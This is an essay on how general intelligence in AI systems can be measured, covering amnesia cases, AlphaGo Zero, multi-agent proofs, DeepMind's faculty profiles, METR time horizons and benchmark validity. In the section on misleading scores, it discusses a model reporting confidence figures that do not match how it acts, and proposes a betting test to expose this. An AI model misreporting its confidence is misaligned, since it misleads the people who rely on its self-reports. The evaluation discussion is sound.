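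Majumdar's main point is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so its average is at least as high whatever the weights. Even rough agreement about the weights narrows the range of possible averages. If every domain must have between 5 and 20 per cent of the total weight, GPT-5's average must lie between 41 and 75.5. That range is too wide for a precise score, but it excludes both zero and full marks. Majumdar himself accepts claims about a limited class of task mixes, as long as the person making the claim says what the class is.

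### People with one severe deficit

After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, a 27-year-old American named Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He kept his vocabulary and much of his earlier knowledge, could hold a conversation, and scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider an AI with a similar profile, which scores 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage. They warn that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit it. Its geometric mean and minimum scores would both be zero. Yet it would be odd to say that Molaison had no general intelligence. He could understand an unfamiliar question and reason about it for as long as he kept it in mind. But he could no longer build on what he had worked out the day before, and he lost much of his independence as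 a result.

Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation. A child who had never been able to store anything would not have learned to speak, let alone reason about unfamiliar questions. Molaison's earlier learning makes him a better comparison for a language model, which also learns a great deal before its weights stop changing. A mind seems to need lasting memory to become generally intelligent, but it can stay generally intelligent after losing the ability to form new memories. Its knowledge will gradually go out of date, as Molaison's did.

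Deaf people and people with severe amnesia can be generally intelligent, but it is hard to imagine saying the same of someone who could remember everything but could not reason. A generalised mean cannot reflect this difference if it gives every domain the same weight. But an employer choosing an AI for a six-month project could reasonably reject one with Molaison's memory deficit, unless its notes were good enough for it to continue the work from one week to the next.

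## Do the abilities have to work together in one system?

Suppose ten programs each get full marks in one domain of the hundred-point scale and can do nothing else. If the examiner starts the right program for each question, the collection scores 100 per cent. But it could not listen to someone describe a leaking roof, look at a photograph of it and plan the repair, because the programs cannot combine their hearing, sight, knowledge and planning on one problem.

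Tests of separate abilities can't show whether a system can use them together. Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate each faculty, because those are the best way to locate a weakness, but they also want to know how well a system uses several faculties at once. For the senses, they recommend testing every combination. Doing the same for their eight basic faculties would take 28 tests for pairs and another 56 for groups of three, so an examiner can only try a sample.

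### Intuition and planning in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, combines two abilities in a way that can be followed step by step. It learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its two parts in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

The first is a neural network that processes a position once and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. This resembles a strong player's intuition, since the network identifies promising moves without calculating what would follow.

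The second part is a search that looks ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move. At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N).

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the network's average evaluation of the positions the move led to. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, and that the constant of proportionality is 1. The search has tried A five times, with an average evaluation of 0.4, so A's total is 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. It has tried B once, with an evaluation of 0.55, so B's total is 0.55 + 0.2/2 = 0.65. The next simulation therefore follows B, even though the network gave A a higher probability. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it has tried most often.

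Neither the network nor the search would get far alone. There are 129,960 ways to place the first two stones on an empty Go board, so 1,600 simulations would be far too few without a network to select which moves to examine. The network's initial estimates are often wrong, and only the search can reveal the errors.

Silver and colleagues measured how much combining the network with search adds. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because the full program had five seconds per move and the network evaluated each position only once. But even without search, the new network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier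 version that did search, had beaten the European champion and was rated 3,144.

That was possible because AlphaGo Zero's planning had trained its intuition. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its first guesses came closer to the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then strengthened the search, which produced better moves for the network to learn from.

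But AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* described AlphaZero, a similar method that could learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Each trained program still played only one of the three games. Combining intuition with planning made these programs much better at their own game but did not increase the range of things they could do.

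### Eleven days of writing proofs

Language-model agents combine a wider range of abilities. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. The agents had to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so the work required both coding and mathematics. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities.

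The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. According to Anthropic, the platform also kept a plain-language description of every theorem so that agents could search for earlier results and reuse them.

The work involved something close to each of the five familiar abilities, and an error in one could spread to the next.

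| Step | Nearest ability | Where an error goes next |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate answer | Intuition | Becomes an assumption in the written reasoning |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning | Puts a false statement or a bad route into the plan |
| The shared plan | Planning | Sends agents to work on the wrong thing |
| Writing and running Lean code | Coding | Lean rejects a faulty proof, but not a badly chosen theorem |
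| Cards and descriptions | Memory | Reaches every agent that builds on the card |

On the eighth day, an agent needed to know how many structures of a certain kind exist. It first answered one, then checked this against a formula in which each structure contributes 1 divided by a whole number and the total has to be 5/12, which a single structure can't contribute. The agent then recalled a fact that implied there were two, which fits, since 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. By reasoning in writing, the agent caught its mistake in recall before carrying it any further.

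On the third day, one agent planned a proof that assumed the coefficients of certain functions have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that this assumption was false. The first agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped the plan.

The agents were worse at estimating how long things would take. On the fourth day, one of them found that a lemma listed as a few days' work depended on a theorem listed as months of work. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, and the agents finished it that evening. They also had to revise their record of which results depended on which, including on the seventh day.

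Running the code in Lean was the most reliable check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a false statement could waste the agents' time but could not get into the finished proof. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A programmer can test a booking system, for example, but may misunderstand what the customer wanted and write tests that repeat the mistake. The run therefore shows how well these abilities can work together when mistakes are unusually easy to catch. Anthropic let Claude choose most of the published excerpts, so they are probably not typical of its reasoning.

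### More time to think

Many language models have an "effort" setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Digital Applied (2026) reports results from Anthropic's own documentation for FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard, realistic programming tasks. At very high effort, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 13.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 5.7 per cent. Even at medium effort, Fable 5 beat every other model at any setting, so it must have scored above 13.4 per cent.

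More reasoning therefore did not let the weaker models catch up. Similarly, in Go, AlphaGo Fan's search did little to make up for its weaker networks. Extra time helps a system most when its initial answers or moves are already good.

AlphaGo Zero is given the rules of Go, so it can compute exactly what position a move will produce. But a language model thinking about a program can only predict what the program will do. If the prediction is wrong, the model may go on reasoning from the mistake until it runs the code.

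### Language and reasoning in brains and models

Language and reasoning appear to be separate abilities in people, though they may seem like a single ability in a language model, which writes its reasoning in words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review many cases of severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some of the patients could still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what someone else believed.

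The hardest case for this view is formal logic, which looks so much like grammar that many philosophers have thought it must depend on language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Neither could reliably tell who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one test, they had to discover the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, which was not significantly different from other people's performance. On puzzles about patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, they explained the rules with gestures or sketches.

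Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults as they solved similar problems. Language areas responded more than four times as strongly to reading sentences as to working out a rule, and they did not respond significantly to harder deductions. Working out rules used a network that is active in many demanding tasks. Deduction from premises used a third set of areas, so even reasoning, which most lists count as one ability, seems to be at least two in the brain.

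On the other side, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that some people with severe aphasia do badly at complex reasoning. These patients can't produce meaningful language and often can't match a single word to a picture. The paper suggests that patients in the more optimistic studies had mainly lost grammar and might still have talked to themselves silently. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so a patient can lose language and reasoning together even if neither depends on the other. This is a good reason to give more weight to people who lost one ability and kept the other. Two such people are enough to show that an adult can reason without normal grammar, but not to rule out help from silent words or to show that a child could learn to reason without language.

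Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the two do not separate cleanly in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) lends this claim some support, since it describes models as encoding many kinds of linguistic structure in one shared space. Its experiments disable parts of a model to see whether particular language problems result, much as a neurologist might study the effects of a brain injury.

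Models' performance suggests more separation between abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) distinguishes getting the form of language right from using language to reason and state facts, and notes that models have been much better at the first. On the hundred-point scale, for example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays and none for on-the-spot reasoning.

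An experiment inside the models supports the same conclusion. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that subtracting language-specific signals from a model's internal state improved its reasoning across languages in all ten models tested. The result shows that reasoning is partly separate from which language the model is using, such as French or Chinese, but not that it is separate from language altogether. The written reasoning steps don't settle whether reasoning depends on language either, because researchers have built models that reason without producing words, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) points out.

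Agüera y Arcas may be right that the separation is less clean in models, but a mind can be general either way, because separate abilities can still work on the same problem. Kean and colleagues stress that separate brain systems have to exchange information constantly. When someone reads a logic problem, for example, the language system has to interpret the sentences before the reasoning system can solve it.

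### Where the system ends

If separate parts can form one mind, an examiner has to decide which parts belong to it. A modern AI product includes a model, its instructions, a search tool, a place to run code and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest, and a score for the model alone would not show how the product behaves in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has distinct modules, and nobody insists on testing them separately.

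When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated its Codex harness, and it reported that the two together finished tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous model and harness. That figure is useful to a customer, who gets both, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

Burnell and colleagues admit that testing the whole system, as they propose, has the awkward consequence that the intelligence attributed to a model depends on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Astra, for example, scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

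Whether a tool spoils a test depends on whether it does the thing being tested. Almost anyone with a calculator can find that 347 × 86 = 29,842, so the right answer is no evidence of skill at arithmetic. But someone who uses a calculator to work out how much paint a shed needs still has to decide what to measure, subtract the door and allow for a second coat, so a right answer is good evidence of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system that looks up historical events online shows that it can search, not that it remembers history. They recommend giving the people used for comparison the same tools.

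A person with a calculator decides when to use it and what to type, whereas the designers of a harness sometimes make such decisions for the model. For example, the harness that gave Claude Opus 4.6 its strategy for one ARC-AGI-3 game, but did not help with another, did part of the model's thinking in advance through choices a person had made. A system deserves more credit for breadth if it chooses its own tools and can use them on problems the tools' designers did not foresee.

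### One mind or many services

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, thought that no single thing inside a mind makes it intelligent. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described minds as large collections of simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on others that begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The one that adds blocks relies on agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place. None of these agents understands towers. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of agents and how they are organised, so he considered it a mistake to look for one general ability.

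Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to whole AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", each doing a limited job such as translating, designing a circuit or checking a contract. If these services could together provide any service that people wanted, including developing new services, they would amount to general intelligence even though no single system was a general agent. Human societies support this idea, since an economy can make a jet engine from raw materials even though no one person can.

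Drexler's argument is a stronger case against unity than Minsky's, because Minsky's agents all belong to one mind. But someone or something still has to divide the job among the services and combine the results. If a person does this, some of the generality is theirs. If another service does it, that service needs to understand what all the others can do, and the arrangement begins to look like one large system. Drexler could accept that description, because his main concern was how safely people could develop AI, and a coordinating service doesn't need lasting goals of its own.

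A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which piece of information will matter. Suppose one service books a customer's holiday at a hotel at 4,000 metres, and another keeps medical records showing that she has a heart condition. Both could do their jobs perfectly and she could still be sent somewhere dangerous, because nothing would prompt either one to consult the other. A single mind that knew both facts might connect them. A shared record would help, as Prove2Me's did, but only if each service could identify what was relevant to its own work.

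Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, made the best-known case for treating the mind as one system in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He objected that psychologists had produced many small theories, each about one task or effect, although the same mind does all the tasks. He wanted one set of mechanisms that could explain perception, memory, problem solving and learning together, and he offered a program called Soar as a candidate. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it sets a goal of resolving that, searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule it can apply at once the next time. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's training turns the results of a slow search into quick first guesses. In both cases, one ability improves another because they belong to the same system.

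AlphaGo Zero also provides some evidence about sharing machinery. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Silver and colleagues found that using a single network for both made move prediction slightly worse but improved the program as a whole by around 600 Elo points. They attribute the gain partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to the network having to represent the board in a way that suited both tasks. Testing the two abilities separately would not have revealed this overall gain.

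Newell's argument is about how to explain human minds, which everyone agrees are single systems. It doesn't show that a general intelligence must be built the same way. But the holiday example shows that abilities must be able to affect each other, including in ways no one planned. Shared machinery allows this, and constant communication between separate parts may too.

### When can abilities be added up?

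In September 2026, several AI systems worked together to solve a problem that no person had solved. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

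An unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem at once, with tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

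The AGI Society uses the case as a warning against adding up abilities across systems. The discovery of the proof isn't evidence that Astra is generally intelligent, because a different, unreleased model found it. The 17 hours of formalisation are evidence about Astra but not about that model, even if it could probably have done the work too. Finding a proof and formalising one require different abilities, and many mathematicians who could check a proof could never have found it.

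It would be just as wrong never to count the abilities of separate systems together. The two models produced a verified solution by working in sequence, so that result belongs to the combination. Unlike the ten specialist programs at the start of this section, which had no way to pass work between them, these models worked on the same problem, and the output of one was the input of the next.

But the combination also included people. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction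 of OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff did some of the planning, such as deciding which problem was most promising and when to share ideas, but did not supply the proof.

Carlini's project at Anthropic required less management. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, over nearly 2,000 sessions and without active human intervention, wrote a program of 100,000 lines that can compile the core of the Linux operating system. That is an average of about 50 lines of the finished program per session, so each session had to build on the shared code that earlier sessions had left. It makes sense to credit the whole team with the compiler, although its members were separate copies of Claude and each session contributed so little.

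The abilities of separate systems can reasonably be added up when the systems can pass work to one another and the claim is about the whole arrangement, including any people who run it. An examiner could test how general the arrangement is without those people by giving it an unfamiliar problem and letting it decide which model should do what. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort was not such a test, because OpenAI's staff made some of those decisions during the work.

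## What evidence would show that a system has breadth?

Solving one unfamiliar problem shows little about how a system would do on others. To establish breadth, an examiner needs to test the system on many kinds of task and compare its scores with people's scores on the same tasks. Without that comparison, the examiner can't tell whether a score of 40 per cent is poor or better than most adults could manage.

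### DeepMind's three stages

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the system on a wide range of tasks covering each of the ten faculties, then giving the same tasks to a large sample of people. Examiners would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

Each task in a test of breadth should target a particular ability. Examiners should keep the tasks private so that no system can have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines. The format should vary, because a system or a person can do unusually well or badly at, say, multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

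The people in the second stage should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States). They should have the same instructions, examples and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues require this schooling because they want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge gained through education. The standard is higher than general intelligence requires, since adults who left school at 14 also have general intelligence.

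Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles. A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people sampled and will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

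Most people are not above the median on every faculty, which is a problem for using the median this way. Suppose scores on each of the ten faculties follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly as ordinary mental tests do. We can treat a person's score on each faculty as a random number for that faculty minus a random number shared by all ten. The person is above the median on all ten only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so only one person in 11 is above the median on everything.

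The other ten would count as having a significant weakness. Under the same assumptions, a typical adult's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile, so a machine whose weakest faculty was at the 30th percentile would have a milder weakness than most people. Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That claim is reasonable if the system does worse than nearly everybody in that faculty, but not if it is only below the median.

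Only about one adult in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, so a system that did would combine abilities that people normally have to find in different experts. Examiners would also need a very large sample to measure the 99th percentile well, because only ten people in a sample of 1,000 are in the top 1 per cent.

Neither result would show how the system performs in a particular job. Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone planning to use a system for real work should still test it on that work from start to finish. The profile would help explain its failures in that test.

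### What the 2026 contest produced

DeepMind ran its contest for new tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Readers of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The complaint is a good argument for independent checks, though a test can be sound even if a machine wrote its description.

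*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for tests of executive functions. In its farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a player who notices may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started.

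The failure is a good match for executive functions, which include changing a plan that no longer works. The human comparison is much weaker. Five people tried the battle games, the other half of Turn Bench, and all of them found the games trivial. But even if 45 per cent of adults would fail, five adults picked at random would all succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The result shows that people can succeed at the games, but five testers are too few to place a model at a human percentile.

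The contest covered only five of the ten faculties, so even excellent entries could not have produced a complete real profile to replace the imaginary ones in DeepMind's paper.

### How a good score can mislead

Leaked test items are the simplest problem. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 60 of them, with their answers, were in a model's training data. The model gets all 60 right and solves half of the other 140, so it scores 65 per cent, although it can solve only 50 per cent of questions it hasn't seen. An examiner could detect the inflated score by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

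Keeping the questions private prevents this kind of memorisation, but developers can still prepare for a familiar format, as with the ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that the winning score on the competition's private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. This is real success on puzzles in that format, but much weaker evidence of ability on other tasks.

Even without leaks, a test can measure something other than its intended target. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes that in 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. For example, a test of metacognition might ask a model how confident it is in each answer, to find out whether it can judge its own knowledge. But zxsimon points out that the model may have learned to produce suitable numbers that don't affect what it does.

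zxsimon suggests making the model bet instead. For example, it might win one point for a correct answer, lose three for a wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer. If it has a probability p of being right, answering gains it an average of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points.

This is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that says it is 90 per cent sure but declines to answer is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it. The inference assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points, so it too may fail to measure what it is meant to, but it at least concerns what the model decides rather than what it says.

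An evaluator can also mislead people by choosing convenient tests, even if every one of them is sound. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a test of advanced mathematics, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable harness, and 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. Those scores average 90, but three of its other results, from a command-line test, a set of expert questions and a test of office work, average 52. This can happen without any dishonesty. Tests with typed questions and definite answers are cheaper to write and mark, so developers have more of them to report, and language models happen to be good at that kind of task.

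### Success half the time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The model may finish much faster. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

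Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives GPT-6's limit as 12 hours of work at 50 per cent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, so these figures suggest that GPT-6 can be trusted with only about an hour of work, even though it can take on more than a day's worth.

We can estimate what stricter standards would imply by drawing a smooth curve through those two points. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. If t is the length of the task in minutes, the curve that fits both figures is

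probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/720)^0.595).

| Required success rate | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | Huxiu's figure |
| 80% | 70 minutes | Huxiu's figure |
| 90% | 18 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 19 seconds | calculated from the curve |

The last row shows how little we can infer about dependable work from a 50 per cent horizon. It is not a serious estimate of what GPT-6 can do, because the curve there is so far from the measured points that a few badly written tasks would be enough to distort it.

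A 50 per cent success rate can still be useful if failures are easy to recognise. Four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94 per cent of the time, and mathematicians can work this way with the proof checker Lean, which rejects faulty proofs. But a client who hands over ten jobs and can't check them has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten done correctly. People fail at long tasks too, so a fair test of breadth would compare the model's success rate with theirs on the same tasks.

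DeepMind has started to test reliability on much easier material. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a benchmark with 544 prompts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that it checks whether models can answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, instead of just once. A model with a 99 per cent chance of answering each prompt correctly would get about 539 right in a single run. If it had to answer each prompt ten times, and its errors were random, it would get all ten answers right for only about 492. DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find other simple tasks that leading models get wrong.

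### From a benchmark to a law firm

Suppose a language model gets 90 per cent on a set of legal questions that come with the relevant text. A software company uses the model to build a research tool that finds the text itself. A law firm has the tool draft memos, its lawyers check the drafts, and the partners decide whether the savings are worth the remaining errors.

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, the linguist Brett Reynolds uses a case like this to distinguish four things: the model's answers on the benchmark, the tool's output, the work after human review, and the consequences of relying on it. The 90 per cent describes only the first. People tend to connect it to the others by saying the model is good at "legal reasoning", a phrase that seems to apply to all four.

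Reynolds borrows an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more questions of the same kind won't help. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, the model's score fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions when somebody supplies the text". Only a different kind of task, such as one where the model must find the current law, can distinguish between them.

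Now suppose the law firm carries out its own study and finds errors in just 2 per cent of the checked memos. Even if both studies are sound, together they don't show that the model will be safe in other firms where lawyers check its work. The firm's result doesn't depend on the benchmark, and would be just as convincing if the model had scored 60 per cent. For its own purposes, the firm can rely on its study instead of the benchmark.

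Reynolds writes the general point as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. The formula says that good evidence for each doesn't guarantee good evidence for the pair. To form a chain, the first has to end where the second begins. In this example, the two studies differ in all five of the respects that Reynolds would compare:

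| | Benchmark | Law firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the model alone | the research tool and a lawyer |
| Cases | questions with the text supplied | requests from one firm's clients |
| Conditions | no searching | live searching and time to revise |
| Outcome | a correct answer | an error left in the finished memo |
| Period | before the tool existed | after the firm adopted it |

Two studies can also cover consecutive steps of a task and still fail to support the conclusion. Suppose two research tools each make errors in 10 per cent of their drafts. The first tool's errors are mostly obvious, and lawyers catch nine out of ten, which leaves errors in 1 per cent of the memos. The second tool's errors are subtle, and lawyers catch only two out of ten, which leaves errors in 8 per cent. Both tools would get the same average score for their drafts, because that score omits how easily lawyers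 can catch the errors.

Companies selling legal research tools inferred how the tools would perform from how they were built. They advertised the tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, because the tools looked up real documents. Reynolds cites a later preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

Breadth is harder to establish than competence at a single job. A law firm can skip the benchmark and test a system on its own procedure, but it learns only about that procedure. Someone who claims that a system is general has to infer how it would do on thousands of tasks that nobody has tested. The best evidence would be a record of examiners correctly predicting, from a system's scores, how it would do at new kinds of work. zxsimon admits that Turn Bench has no such record, and adds that psychologists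 have decades of research linking people's test results to their success at work, but little such research exists for language models.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the years. Its starting point was that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Besides ARC-AGI-3, it collected these scores:

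| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | office processes | 41.4% |

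吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When will AGI really have arrived?"), reads such results as showing that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, but often fails when a process is long and its goals are vague. This is plausible, since developers can train models on problems that software can mark. But the scores alone don't establish it, because they come without the second stage of DeepMind's procedure. Astra has a serious weakness if experienced office workers would get 95 per cent on AutomationBench, but it is already better than they are if they would get 35 per cent.

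Comparing Astra with adults in mathematics hardly requires testing a sample of them, because very few adults with a secondary education could solve even one FrontierMath problem. Astra must therefore be far above the 99th percentile. But raising its FrontierMath score from 90 to 97.6 per cent would not widen the range of things it can do.

Some of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Astra would probably do at least as well in conversation as its predecessors, but this is an inference from one system to another, and nobody would accept such an inference for a test of memory if the new model stored memories differently. The AGI Society adds that Astra had still not been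 directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Several older proposed tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, also require a body. A single total score for physical tasks could hide whether a system lacks reliability or breadth. Suppose a model controlled a robot through ten household tasks, with ten attempts at each, and succeeded in 60 of the 100 attempts. It might succeed about 60 per cent of the time at every task, which would be a problem of reliability, or it might nearly always succeed at six tasks and nearly always fail at the other four, which would be a problem of breadth.

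Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have proposed a test of ten very different tasks, which makes it less dependent on any single format. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, turning written proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited these criteria in response to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived.

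The variety helps because a developer could not easily prepare for all ten tasks by training on one type of question. The test also allows two failures, so a single odd gap would not disqualify a system. But several of the tasks are far beyond ordinary people, who can follow a film but won't win a Nobel Prize or write a Pulitzer-standard book. A system that passed would have great depth as well as breadth, while a system that failed might still be as broad as the average adult, so the test is much better at confirming general intelligence than at ruling it out.

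### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, assessed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 less formally. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines an AGI as an AI that can match most experts at the majority of intellectual work done on a computer. This excludes physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most whole jobs. Even on this narrower definition, he concluded that Fable was "almost" an AGI, and he called it "Jagged AGI".

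One of his tasks was to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. Fable is unlikely to have memorised a solution to such an obscure task, so its success is better evidence of adaptability than many benchmark scores.

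Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable produced material on 35 major works, including what Auden had written about them, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations that ignored Auden's comments. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them on its own. In DeepMind's terms, this looks like a weakness in metacognition, although Mollick wonders whether he failed to say what he wanted.

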